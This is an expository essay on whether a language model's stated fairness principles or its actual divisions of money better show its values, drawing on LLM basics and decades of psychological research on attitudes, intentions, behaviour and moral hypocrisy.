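# Attitudes, behaviour and revealed preference as guides to whether language models value fairness

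## The question and the background it needs

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that produce text in reply to text. People ask them what is fair and also ask them to divide things, such as a bonus, a list of chores or the places on a course. The two kinds of answer can disagree. Suppose a manager asks a model whether people who contribute equally should receive equal pay, and it answers yes. The manager then describes two employees who contributed equally to a project and asks the model to divide a $100 bonus between them. It proposes $60 for one and $40 for the other. Which of these outputs, if either, shows what the model values?

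The statement about equal pay is an endorsement, meaning what a person or model says is fair when asked about principles or about itself. The division of the bonus is an allocation, meaning a division of money, goods, burdens or opportunities that a person or model proposes or carries out. Psychologists have studied mismatches between what people say and what they do since the 1930s, when Richard LaPiere compared what American hotel and restaurant owners said about serving Chinese guests with how they had treated them. Economists infer what people want from what they choose, a doctrine called revealed preference. Researchers have now found similar mismatches in language models. Whether a model's deeds should count for more than its words, as is commonly held of people, depends partly on what kind of process produced the $60 and $40 shares.

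### How language models work

A language model is a network of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine what the model produces. Developers set the weights by training the model. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts how a piece of human text continues, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The model predicts text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* estimates that a token in the company's Claude models covers about 3.5 English characters.

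Predicting text well takes more than a knowledge of grammar. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what David wants and how people in his position behave. In their sample continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference. They use "persona" to mean a character that a model has learned to simulate. A model that has only been pre-trained can continue an egalitarian's speech or a miser's will, depending on which it is given.

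The second stage, post-training, narrows this range. Developers train the model further on demonstrations, such as sample dialogues in which an assistant answers well. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank two or more candidate answers and training makes answers like the higher-ranked ones more probable. The resulting model still continues text, but the text is now a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues regard post-training as refining that one persona. They think it is risky to attribute values to the underlying network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, much as a reader attributes ambitions to David. They are unsure how complete this picture is. If they are right, "what does the model value?" is a question about a character, and a different character might divide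 the bonus differently.

Feedback on what a model says about fairness does not necessarily change how it allocates resources. When raters prefer a thoughtful answer about equal pay, the model becomes more likely to give such answers, but only testing can show whether the same training changes how it splits a bonus. Outsiders can seldom look up what the raters saw, because developers publish little about how they make most of the advanced models.

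At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. This process, called sampling, can give different answers to the same question. The temperature setting controls how far the draws stray from the most probable token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable one, yet commercial services still return varying answers to identical requests. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. The $60/$40 split is therefore only one sample. If the same request were run a hundred times, the split would be a fluke if ninety runs gave $50 each, but a regularity to explain if ninety gave $60 and $40. The endorsement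 also needs to be checked over repeated runs.

A model can draw only on its weights and the text in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens the window to a working memory, which holds up to a million tokens in the company's current models. The window includes the conversation so far, the reply in progress and the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. These instructions might be to answer with a single letter or to speak as a hard-nosed finance director. In many current models, the window also holds a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer.

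The model itself carries nothing over from one session to the next. Even continuity within a single conversation usually depends on resending the earlier messages. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Using the Messages API*, explains that by default each request must contain the full history. Programmers may also write the Assistant's earlier messages themselves, so a transcript can contain an endorsement that the model never produced. Some products add memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a feature that can bring details from past chats into new ones, unless the user turns it off or opens a temporary chat without personalisation.

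How one reads the bonus example therefore depends on whether the manager made both requests in one conversation. If so, the endorsement was in the context window when the model divided the money, and the split contradicts it. If the manager used two sessions without a memory feature, the model had no record of the endorsement. A person who praises equal pay on Monday and departs from it on Friday can remember what they said. The two sessions have no such memory, though they share the model's weights and any instructions the deployer supplies to both.

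### Dividing money, and rules for doing it

Economists often use the dictator game to study how people divide money. An experimenter gives one participant, the dictator, a fixed sum, say $10. The dictator decides how much to pass to a second participant, who cannot refuse, bargain or retaliate. Usually neither learns who the other is. Someone who cared only about their own money would keep all $10, so a gift needs another explanation, which might be kindness, a rule about fair shares or a wish not to look greedy. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) brings together more than a hundred such experiments from the previous 25 years.

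In some versions of the dictator game, the dictator may also take money from the recipient, so giving nothing is no longer the least generous choice. Engel reported no statistically significant effect of this change. Zhang and Ortmann's 2014 reanalysis, listed in the replication record FORRT's *Dictator games*, found Engel's results robust in general but did find a significant effect of allowing taking. An allocation is therefore a choice among particular options, and the same dictator might choose differently if the options changed.

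The manager's request has the model divide money between two other people, with no share of its own, so it is not a dictator game. But in both cases we can ask which rule the division follows, and six rules matter most.

| Rule | What it asks of a division | Numerical case |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | Everyone receives the same amount | $100 between two people: $50 each |
| Pay by contribution | Shares match what each person put in | Six hours' work and four hours' work: $60 and $40 |
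| Proportionality | Each of n people receives at least 1/n of the total value, as that person values it | Four people share goods worth $236 to Ann: Ann's share must be worth at least $59 to her |
| Envy-freeness | Nobody prefers another person's share to their own | Ann's share is worth $73 to her: nobody else's may be worth more than $73 to her |
| Maximin | The worst-off person does as well as possible | $55 and $90 beats $50 and $50 |
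| Total welfare | The sum of everyone's benefit is as large as possible | $40 and $120 beats $55 and $90 |

Ann's figures come from *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), which puts people and language models in the place of a pirate sharing treasure with three others. In its sample question, the pirate values all ten items at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket, worth $73. This share is proportional because it exceeds a quarter of the total, which is $59. It may still fail envy-freeness if another pirate holds the diamond, the radio and the stone bust, which the first pirate values at $101. When values add up, an envy-free share is always proportional too, because someone who values their own share at least as much as each of the n shares must hold at least 1/n of the total.

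Two of the terms are easy to misread. In everyday speech, "proportional" pay means pay by contribution, but in the mathematics of fair division, proportionality does not depend on contribution. Maximin compares whole divisions by their worst-off member, while the maximin share is a minimum that Han and colleagues calculate separately for each person. It is the most a person could guarantee by sorting all the goods into n piles, one per person, and then receiving the worst pile. With two people and items worth $6, $5 and $3, the best sorting puts the $6 item in one pile and the other two items in the second, so the maximin share is $6, which is $1 less than the proportional share of $7.

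For two equal contributors and $100 in cash, the first five rules in the table all require $50 each. Total welfare, measured in dollars, is $100 under every split. No fairness rule here therefore justifies a $60/$40 split, which makes the example unusually clear. By contrast, a model that endorses equality and then picks $55 for one person and $90 for the other over $50 each might be following maximin. Calling it inconsistent would require guessing what "equality" meant in its answer.

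### The argument from people to models

The case for trusting the split over the statement has three premises:

1. In people, stated fairness attitudes predict behaviour only weakly.
2. When words and conduct conflict, conduct is the better guide to a person's values.
3. A model's endorsements and allocations are related as a person's words and conduct are.

The conclusion that one should treat a model's allocations as its values goes further than the advice to test what models allocate. An employer has reason enough to follow that advice because one employee is $10 short, whatever the model values.

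Psychologists use the correlation coefficient, r, to measure how closely attitudes and behaviour are related. Suppose researchers record how strongly each of several hundred people favours equal sharing, and how much each then gives away. They convert each score to its distance above or below the group's average, in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average). They then multiply each person's two converted scores together, and r is the average of those products. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. If someone's attitude is one standard deviation above average, the best straight-line prediction is that their giving is r standard deviations above average.

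At r = 0.3, attitudes account for 9 per cent of the variation in giving (the square of r), and at r = 0.5 for 25 per cent. Suppose someone bets that each person whose attitude is more egalitarian than the median will also give more than the median amount. With no correlation, the bet wins half the time. If both measures follow a bell curve, it wins about 60 times in 100 at r = 0.3 and about 67 times at r = 0.5. Correlations of this size are useful for forecasting how a crowd will behave but not much use for judging one colleague.

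A correlation compares people's relative positions and ignores how much they actually give. If everyone gave exactly $20 less than they had called fair, r would be 1 even though nobody had kept to their word. Correlation is also symmetric, so words predict conduct exactly as well as the reverse. A low r can show that words and conduct often differ, but not which of them to believe. The first premise therefore gives a strong reason to ask the question, but the answer has to come from the second.

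The claim that conduct is the better guide to values has two readings. Suppose a human manager speaks up for equal pay but pays two equal contributors $60 and $40. On the evidential reading, the speeches and the payments are both evidence of the manager's values, and the payments are the stronger evidence, perhaps because paying people costs money and talking does not. This evidence can mislead, since the manager may have misread the timesheets or been following orders. On the constitutive reading, valuing equal pay consists in paying equally when one has the choice, and there is no further fact for the payments to be evidence of. On this reading, a manager who freely and regularly pays equal contributors $60 and $40 does not value equal pay, however sincere the speeches. Revealed preference fits either reading, depending on whether one takes choices to indicate preferences or to define them.

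For a model, the evidential reading needs a reason to treat splits as better evidence of values than statements. The reason that applies to people does not transfer easily, because the model loses nothing by producing either output and the same sampling procedure produces both. Training might supply another reason, if human feedback has shaped the statements more than the splits. The constitutive reading needs no such reason, but it does need a pattern of choices, because a single $60/$40 split is too little to constitute a value. The model's allocations would have to be consistent across runs, sums of money and wordings of the request, and someone would have to decide whether a pattern that changes with the system prompt belongs to the model or to the persona.

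## How well people's attitudes predict what they do

Between 1930 and 1932 Richard LaPiere, a sociologist at Stanford University, toured the United States with a young Chinese couple. American law then restricted Chinese immigration, and hostile stereotypes of Chinese people were common. According to the lecture slides *Attitudes and Behaviour*, they visited 67 places to sleep and 184 places to eat, and only one turned them away, an auto-camp that LaPiere described as "rather inferior". LaPiere thought 72 of the restaurants and cafés treated them with more than ordinary consideration.

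Six months after the visits, LaPiere wrote to ask the establishments, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" Of the 128 that replied, 118 answered no, nine were unsure and one answered yes. Since only one place had refused the couple in person, at least 117 of the 118 that answered no had served them. LaPiere also wrote to places the party had never visited, and 113 of the 128 that replied answered no, so the visits probably did not cause the refusals.

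The gap is enormous, but it does not show how well the answers predicted the conduct, because it does not show whether the more hostile owners behaved worse than the others. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues point out in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* that strong correlations cannot appear where either measure hardly varies, and here almost everyone refused on paper and almost everyone served the couple. Like the people in the earlier example who all gave $20 less than they had called fair, LaPiere's owners showed a large gap between their words and deeds.

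LaPiere's study may not show that anyone's words and deeds conflicted. Dillehay objected in 1973 that whoever answered the letter may not have served the couple. A desk clerk or waiter dealt with the guests, while an owner or manager may well have dealt with the post. LaPiere's presence may also have helped the couple get served, although staff served them 31 times when he was absent. The letter asked about "members of the Chinese race", and an owner reading that could have pictured someone quite different from the couple, who were well dressed, spoke unaccented English and were, in LaPiere's words, "skillful smilers".

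Howerton, Meltzer and Olson found a similar pattern in 2012. They emailed bed and breakfasts about a honeymoon booking, and owners declined or ignored the request more often when it came from a man with a male partner than from a man with a female partner. There was no such difference for women. When the researchers telephoned a different sample of bed and breakfasts, every one accepted, whatever the caller's apparent sexual orientation. The study does not answer Dillehay's objection, because the two sets of responses again came from different people. It also compares two kinds of behaviour rather than an attitude with behaviour, since ignoring an email is an action too. It does suggest that people refuse more readily when they do not have to speak to the person they are refusing.

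LaPiere's conclusion was narrower than the one most readers took from the study. He defined a social attitude as a pattern of behaviour in particular social situations, and doubted that a questionnaire could measure it. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, accordingly describe the discrepancy as one between people's true attitudes, meaning their tendencies to act, and their questionnaire answers. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, goes further and argues that we infer attitudes only from behaviour. If so, answering a letter and serving a meal are both behaviour, and we need a further argument to show that the meal is better evidence.

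### From Corey to the modern estimates

Corey's 1937 study avoided both of the main problems with LaPiere's, because it measured what the same people said and did, and those people differed from one another. At the start of a semester, college students completed a questionnaire on their attitudes to cheating. They then marked their own tests, which gave them repeated chances to cheat. Their attitudes were almost uncorrelated with their cheating. This supports the first premise much better than anything in LaPiere's letters.

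By the late 1960s, researchers had reported at least 45 studies comparing people's verbal attitudes with their observed behaviour. Some tried to predict absenteeism from job satisfaction, for instance, or attendance at union meetings from attitudes to unions. Wicker reviewed this literature in 1969 and concluded that the correlations were "rarely above .30, and often are near zero". Wicker also found little evidence for "stable, underlying attitudes within the individual" that influence both what people say and what they do. This second claim is much stronger than the first, because correlations would also be low if people had such attitudes but researchers had measured them badly or picked acts that expressed them poorly.

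Many psychologists suspected that people answered questionnaires in ways that made them look good. If so, a measure that hides its purpose should predict behaviour better. Researchers tried disguised questions and bodily reactions such as sweating and widening pupils. A 1970 review by Kidder and Campbell found that few of them checked whether these measures predicted anything, and that when they did check, undisguised questions predicted better. On the evidence of that period, therefore, people's wish to look good does not explain Wicker's figures.

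Later estimates of the correlation are higher. They come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies statistically. Ajzen and colleagues collect the main ones, including those by Kim and Hunter (1993), Eckes and Six (1994), Glasman and Albarracín (2006) and, for health behaviour, McEachan and colleagues (2011). Two others are Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior*, and Wallace, Paulson and colleagues (2005), in *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*

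| Meta-analysis | What it covers | Results pooled | Mean r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Hunter | Various behaviours | 138 | 0.47 |
| Eckes and Six | Various behaviours | 396 | 0.39 |
| Kraus | Various behaviours | 88 | 0.38 |
| Wallace and colleagues | Various behaviours, excluding mere intentions | 466 | 0.36 |
| Glasman and Albarracín | New attitudes to unfamiliar things | 128 | 0.51 |
| McEachan and colleagues | Health behaviours | 209 | 0.31 (corrected for measurement error) |

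Ajzen and colleagues give Kraus's mean as 0.38 in their tabulation and 0.36 in their text, but this difference matters less than measurement error. If a questionnaire gives the same person somewhat different scores on different days, its correlation with other measures will be lower. The usual correction divides the observed r by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where reliability is roughly how well a measure correlates with a repetition of itself. This kind of correction raises Eckes and Six's figure from 0.39 to 0.49. Kim and Hunter also corrected for the crude sorting of continuous scores into two classes, and their figure rises from 0.47 to 0.79. The corrected figures estimate how closely attitude and behaviour would correspond if researchers could measure both perfectly, but anyone predicting a colleague's conduct from one questionnaire has to rely on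 the uncorrected figures.

The rise in correlations since Wicker does not by itself refute his conclusion, for two reasons. First, Wicker's studies mostly used broad attitudes to predict particular acts, while the later collections include studies that measured attitudes to the act itself. Second, many studies rely on people's own reports of what they did. Kraus found higher correlations in those studies, where one statement is used to predict another. The first premise concerns conduct that somebody else observed, and the correlation for that is probably lower than the averages in the table.

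How well attitudes predict behaviour also varies a lot around the average. Wallace and colleagues pooled 797 studies to test whether people's circumstances weaken the link. When the social pressure to perform an act and the difficulty of performing it were both average, the correlation between attitude and behaviour was 0.41. When both were one standard deviation higher, it was 0.30, which means attitudes accounted for 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour rather than 17. Ajzen and colleagues interpret this result slightly differently, arguing that some difficult acts, such as having an abortion, require money, a provider and time off work, and that a person's opinion of abortion cannot be expected to predict whether all of these will be available.

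Glasman and Albarracín found that attitudes predict behaviour better when they are stable over time and when people have expressed them repeatedly. Direct experience seems to help as well. In a 1977 experiment by Regan and Fazio, some participants worked on five kinds of puzzle while others only read descriptions and saw solved examples. All then said how interesting each kind was and had 15 minutes to play with whichever they liked. Stated interest correlated with the two measures of what they played at 0.51 and 0.54 among those who had tried the puzzles, and at 0.22 and 0.20 among those who had not. The effect of experience is less certain across studies. In Glasman and Albarracín's data, it lost statistical significance under a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from study to study. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* cites evidence that prediction is also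 better when people know more about the subject. Someone who has never had to divide a bonus may have a sincere opinion about equal pay that poorly predicts how they would divide one.

### Asking about the same act

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate two kinds of mismatch, as Ajzen and colleagues do, following Schuman and Johnson. Literal inconsistency is saying one will do a specific thing and then not doing it. An owner who wrote that the hotel would refuse Chinese guests and then admitted some would be literally inconsistent. LaPiere's letter therefore measured an intention more than an attitude. Evaluative inconsistency is the failure of a general attitude to predict one particular act. Most of the studies Wicker reviewed were of this second kind. In one, by DeFleur and Westie in 1958, white participants' attitudes to African Americans failed to predict whether they would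 agree to be photographed with a black person of the opposite sex.

A general attitude does not determine which specific acts a person will perform. Two people may be equally devoted to their church while one gives money and the other organises the picnic. A researcher who records only donations will call the second person inconsistent. In 1977, Ajzen and Fishbein proposed a remedy called the principle of compatibility, under which attitudes predict behaviour best when both are measured for the same action, target, context and time. To predict whether someone will take a course at a local college, for example, a researcher should ask about their attitude to enrolling (action) in that course (target) at that college (context) in the next term it runs (time).

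Davidson and Jaccard showed the effect in 1979 with a sample of married women. They asked the women four questions about contraception, then recorded whether the women used oral contraceptives over the next two years.

| Attitude measured | Correlation with use |
|---|---|
| Towards birth control | 0.08 |
| Towards oral contraceptives | 0.32 |
| Towards using oral contraceptives | 0.53 |
| Towards using oral contraceptives during the next two years | 0.57 |

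Each row covers the same women and the same behaviour, and only the question differs. Someone who had asked only about birth control would have doubted, as Wicker did, whether attitudes matter. Most of the improvement in prediction came from naming the pill and then from asking about using it, while specifying the period added little.

Other studies have also found that attitudes towards a specific act predict it better than general attitudes do. Kraus found eight studies that varied only how closely the attitude measured matched the behaviour. Attitudes towards the act correlated with it at 0.54 on average, and general attitudes at 0.13. Eckes and Six, however, found higher correlations in studies of attitudes to objects than in studies of attitudes to behaviour. But those studies differed in many other ways, and where a single study had measured both kinds of attitude, attitudes to the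 behaviour had the higher correlation.

Some psychologists dislike the remedy because they fear that an attitude to using one contraceptive in one period is too narrow to be of much psychological interest. Ajzen and colleagues reply that the principle requires only that the measures of attitude and behaviour match, so a researcher interested in energy conservation in general should measure both broadly. They are right about the principle, but the worry still has some force for anyone interested in values. A person's attitude to splitting a particular bonus equally may predict very well how they split it, yet tell us little about whether they care about fairness.

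### Adding up many acts

Broad attitudes predict behaviour across many acts better than they predict single acts. In 1974 Fishbein and Ajzen measured participants' attitudes to religion on several scales and asked which of 100 religious acts they performed. The attitudes mostly predicted single acts poorly, but their correlations with the total number of acts performed were between 0.61 and 0.71.

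A little arithmetic shows how weak relations can add up to a strong one. Suppose every act correlates with the attitude at r and with every other act at c. If each act carries equal weight, the correlation between the attitude and the sum of k acts is

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c).

With r = 0.2 and c = 0.1, one act correlates with the attitude at 0.20, the sum of ten at 0.46 and the sum of a hundred at 0.61. Whatever is peculiar to a single occasion, such as a headache on Sunday morning, tends to cancel out, while the attitude pushes in the same direction every time. The numbers are only an illustration, but they show that Fishbein and Ajzen's two findings are compatible. (Participants reported their own religious acts, so the 0.61 to 0.71 may flatter the attitude scales somewhat.)

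Aggregating different acts reduces noise and also covers more of the behaviour being studied. Ajzen and colleagues point out that a single act, however accurately a researcher records it, cannot capture something as broad as discrimination. A landlord might rent willingly to people with a mental illness but never hire one, so the researcher has to sample the different ways people favour or disfavour the group.

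In a 1982 study, Sivacek and Crano surveyed students at their university, which was considering a comprehensive examination that students would have to pass to graduate. They measured attitudes to the plan, then recorded whether each student signed a petition against it, whether they volunteered to help the campaign and how many hours they pledged. They also combined these three measures into one scale and sorted students by how much the examination would affect them personally.

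| Students | Correlation with single acts | Correlation with the combined scale |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.34 to 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Least affected third | 0.24 to 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Most affected third | 0.60 to 0.74 | 0.82 |

Combining only three acts clearly improved prediction. Personal stake mattered at least as much. Among students with the most to lose, attitudes predicted even single acts at least as well as they predicted the combined scale in the whole sample. The same attitude scale can therefore barely predict behaviour or predict it very well, depending on which people are asked and how many acts are counted. Likewise, a hundred allocations would be a fairer test of a general endorsement of equality than the manager's single bonus, provided they varied in what was divided and between whom.

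### When one response is harder than the other

Compatibility and aggregation deal with evaluative inconsistency, but they do not help with LaPiere's owners, whose letters concerned more or less the same act they faced in person. Donald Campbell proposed in 1963 that the contradiction in such cases may be only apparent. Refusing by letter and refusing in person may both express one disposition, prejudice against Chinese people, but refusing in person is harder because it means turning away two smiling people at the desk. A strongly prejudiced owner would then refuse in both situations, an unprejudiced owner in neither, and an owner in between only by letter.

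| Reply to the letter | Treatment of the couple | Campbell's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | Strong prejudice |
| Refuses | Serves | Moderate prejudice |
| Accepts | Serves | Little or no prejudice |
| Accepts | Refuses | Real inconsistency |

Only the last row breaks the order, because there the owner does the harder thing, refusing guests in person, but not the easier one, refusing them by letter. LaPiere received one acceptance by letter and met one refusal in person, so at most one of the 128 establishments that replied can belong in that row. The study most often cited for a conflict between words and deeds therefore contains almost no conflict in Campbell's sense. Campbell used the term pseudo-inconsistency for owners who refused guests by letter but accepted them in person.

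The Rasch model, a standard model of test scores, can express this idea in numbers. It gives each person a strength of disposition θ and each response a difficulty δ, and sets the probability of the response at 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). If every owner has the same moderate prejudice, θ = 0, and refusing has a difficulty of −2.5 by letter and 5.5 in person, the model gives a 92 per cent chance of refusing by letter and a 0.4 per cent chance in person, almost exactly what LaPiere found. This fit is not evidence for Campbell's account, because two freely chosen difficulties can reproduce any two rates of refusal. Testing the account requires either evidence, apart from the mismatch itself, of which response is harder, or an independent measure of whether the people in the second row are moderates.

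Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal ran the second kind of test in 2004. Participants could agree to give money to a scholarship fund, both hypothetically and with real payment. Some agreed in the hypothetical case but declined in the real one. On Campbell's account, these people should have had only moderately favourable attitudes to contributing, but their attitudes were no less favourable than those of people who agreed both times. Sheeran found much the same when reanalysing data on physical exercise. Other findings fit Campbell's account. Kaiser and colleagues ordered 50 environmental acts by difficulty and could then predict how likely a person was to perform a given act from their estimated position on the scale. In Fishbein's unpublished data on marijuana, people who had intended not to use it but did so held attitudes between those of consistent users and consistent abstainers.

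Ajzen and colleagues consider the question open, though they say Campbell's account cannot explain every case. Still, on that account, someone who praises equal shares and then keeps the larger one may care about equality enough to praise it but not enough to give up $20. That behaviour alone does not show moral hypocrisy, in which a person wants to appear fair while avoiding the sacrifice that being fair requires.

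### From intention to action

Literal inconsistency also has a more ordinary explanation, which is that people form an intention and something gets in its way. Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour tries to say what. It treats intention as the immediate cause of an act and traces the intention to three things. One is the person's attitude to performing the act. Another is the subjective norm, meaning the social pressure they perceive to do it or not to do it. The last is perceived behavioural control, their sense of whether they are able to. A human manager deciding on two bonuses might think equal payment right, expect the director to want a difference, and doubt whether the payroll rules allow an even split. In its simplest form,

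intention = w₁ × attitude + w₂ × norm + w₃ × control,

where researchers estimate the weights separately for each behaviour and population. Actual control then affects how far the intention turns into conduct. If the rules forbid an even split, the manager's intention makes no difference.

The theory predicts intentions and behaviour reasonably well, and researchers have begun to try it on language models too. In the meta-analyses that Ajzen and colleagues review, attitude, norm and control have a combined correlation with intention of 0.63 to 0.71. In 2002, Sheeran pooled the existing meta-analyses of intention and behaviour and found a correlation of 0.53, which accounts for 28 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Perceived control usually adds only about 2 percentage points, although it added 12 in a study of smokers who felt they had little power over their smoking. A newer meta-analysis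 of health studies, *Meta-Analysis of the Reasoned Action Approach (RAA) to Understanding Health Behaviors*, again finds that behaviour has medium to large correlations with intention, with people's belief that they are capable of the act, and with how pleasant they expect it to be.

These correlations hide a difference between "yes" and "no" answers. For socially approved acts, a "no" is much better evidence of what people will do than a "yes", and most endorsements of fairness are a "yes". People who do not intend to use condoms, attend a cancer screening or exercise rarely do so, but between 26 and 57 per cent of those who intend to do these things don't. In 1965, Linn found the same pattern among female students who were asked whether they would release photographs of themselves with a black man to promote better race relations. Those who said they were unwilling later signed very few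 releases, while only about half of the very willing followed through.

Intentions also change. In one reanalysis of studies of condom use, intention and behaviour correlated at 0.60 after a month and at 0.12 after a year. Sheeran, Orbell and Trafimow asked students twice, five weeks apart, how much they intended to study over the winter vacation. Intention correlated with later studying at 0.58 among students whose answers had stayed fairly steady and at 0.08 among the others, but a single answer would not have shown which group a student was in.

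Adding people's past behaviour to the theory often improves its predictions of what they will do next. In a study of student exercise by Norman and Smith, the theory's variables accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in later exercise, and adding past exercise raised this to 54 per cent. Some of this improvement arises because researchers usually count past and later acts in the same units but measure intention as a likelihood. Courneya and McAuley asked people both how likely they were to exercise in the next four weeks and how many times they intended to. Past and later exercise correlated at 0.62. The correlation fell only to 0.55 when the researchers held the stated likelihood constant, but to 0.34 when they held the stated number constant.

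These correlations do not show whether intentions cause behaviour. To address that, Webb and Sheeran collected 47 experiments in 2006 that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. The treated and untreated groups differed by 0.66 standard deviations in intention (d = 0.66) and 0.36 in behaviour (d = 0.36). If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of the untreated group, but outdid only about 64 per cent of them in behaviour. This smaller effect on behaviour is roughly what the correlation of 0.53 predicts, so it does not indicate a further gap between words and deeds. If the relation is a straight line, a shift of 0.66 in intention would produce a shift of about 0.35 in behaviour.

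Some failures to act on an intention have little to do with what people want. When asked why they failed, people often say they forgot. Gollwitzer found that people do much better if they decide in advance when, where and how they will act, and 94 tests of this technique show a mean effect of d = 0.65 on reaching their goals. If a note of the time and place would have got someone to a screening they missed, it is hard to argue that they did not value their health.

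### What the first premise can claim

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the first premise, which says that people's stated fairness attitudes predict their behaviour only weakly. A general attitude predicts a single act weakly, with correlations often below 0.2. Correlations remain that low in research on explicit and implicit prejudice, where psychologists still mostly pair broad attitudes with specific acts. An attitude to a particular act, or an intention to perform it, correlates with that act at around 0.5, and a general attitude can correlate with a varied collection of relevant acts at 0.6 or more. Weak prediction is typical of studies that measure attitudes and behaviour at different levels of generality, rather than of attitudes as such, so the low correlations do not justify Wicker's doubt about whether people have stable attitudes.

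A correlation of 0.5 still leaves three quarters of the variation in behaviour unexplained, and many people who sincerely intend to do something do not do it. These are reasons not to predict a single act from a single statement, but they do not show that what people say about their values is uninformative.

The manager's two requests to the model in the bonus example are mismatched in this way, because one asks about a principle and the other about $100 and two employees. A compatible question would describe the same two employees and ask how the model should divide the bonus. If the model answered $50 each and then proposed $60 and $40, its proposal would contradict its answer, and neither compatibility nor aggregation could explain the contradiction.

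This research is mostly about health, religion, prejudice and politics. Very little of it concerns fairness, so the averages may not apply to it. Eckes and Six found that attitudes matched behaviour most closely in political activism. They found one of the weakest matches in altruism, which is probably the closest of their categories to sharing money fairly.

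## Fairness in people's words and in their allocations

In the 1990s Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, devised an experiment that records both what people do and what they think is fair in the same decision. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) describes the procedure. A participant, alone behind a closed door, assigns one of two tasks to themselves and the other to another person. One task is easy and earns a raffle ticket for a $30 prize, while the other is dull and earns nothing. The two people will never meet, and the other person will never learn that anybody chose.

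*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, 1997) reported three small studies of this kind with 80 female undergraduates. In the first, the experimenter did not mention morality. Sixteen of the 20 participants took the better task, but only one said afterwards that this was moral. Sie reports that, on a scale from 1 to 9, those who took the better task rated the morality of their choice at 4.4 on average, and those who gave it away rated theirs at 8.4. The principle of compatibility cannot explain this mismatch, because the judgement and the act concern the same decision.

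In the second study, the experimenter told participants that earlier ones had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, and left a coin for them to use if they wished. Ten of the 20 flipped it, and nine of those ten took the better task. If all ten had followed the coin, about five would have taken it, so if five lost the toss, four of them overrode it. The chance of nine or more people winning ten fair tosses is 11 in 1,024, or about 1 per cent, so some participants almost certainly did not follow the result.

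Flipping the coin did not help the other person, since nine of the ten participants who didn't flip it also took the better task. But those who took the better task after flipping rated the morality of their choice at 7.11, against 3.56 for those who took it without flipping. Some of the flippers had won honestly and had good reason to be satisfied. In a later version, Batson's team labelled the two sides of the coin so that the meaning of each was clear, and secretly watched the participants. The results barely changed. Participants who flipped and cheated rated themselves at 5.56, still above the 3.89 of those who had not flipped.

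Sie describes other variations. When participants believed the other person would hear how they had assigned the tasks, 80 per cent used the coin, but they got the better task as often as before. When poor performance could bring electric shocks, only 30 per cent used it. With a mirror on the wall, which makes people more aware of themselves, the results were fair among those who flipped the coin. Yet when nobody had mentioned a standard of fairness beforehand, the mirror seemed to change participants' standards instead of their conduct. Four said taking the better task was the most moral choice, an answer almost nobody had given before. The groups were small, so the percentages are rough.

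### Were the endorsements sincere?

Batson's explanation is moral hypocrisy, in which people want to look fair to themselves as well as to others. On this reading participants sincerely judged an equal chance to be fair, since most of them marked themselves down for ignoring it, but would not give up a raffle ticket to act on that judgement. Looking fair can also be profitable. In bargaining games where one player could punish another, Lönnqvist, Rilke and Walkowitz (2015), in *On why hypocrisy thrives*, found that people could escape punishment for an unfair offer by blaming a coin flip, even if nobody could check that they had flipped a coin. (This motive does not carry over directly to a model with no share in the bonus it divides.)

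Lin and Miller (2021), in *A dynamic perspective on moral choice*, explain the participants' behaviour more charitably. They propose that people flip the coin hoping to win, because a win brings the better task without any guilt. Only those who lose start looking for an excuse, and the one available is that they were free to take the better task all along. One of the two summarises their four studies in INSEAD Knowledge's *We All Want to Be Good*. In one study, participants rated how happy they would be with each possible outcome on a seven-point scale. Winning the better task by a coin toss scored 5.91, taking it without a toss 5.24 and losing it by a toss 3.58.

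Another of the studies tests sincerity more directly. Lin and Miller reminded 804 people that a coin toss was considered the fairest method, then offered them an automated randomiser whose decision would be final. The better task carried a potential $10 bonus. The randomiser was chosen by 495 people (62 per cent), who gave up a guaranteed claim to the better task for an even chance of it. People who wanted to appear fair only if they could still keep the better task should have refused. Those who accepted may still have wanted self-respect or the experimenter's good opinion, but they were willing to risk losing the better task for it.

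In the last study, participants could choose whether to use the randomiser and whether to follow its result. Fifty-four per cent used it. Of those who lost and then assigned the tasks ostensibly by its result, about half gave themselves the better task anyway. Losers were also much more likely than winners to "un-click" the randomiser, as if they had never used it. If half of all losers cheat, about three-quarters of people who flip will end up with the better task. In a group of ten, nine or more would then get it by chance roughly a quarter of the time. We therefore cannot tell from Batson's nine out of ten whether people meant to cheat from the start or gave in after losing.

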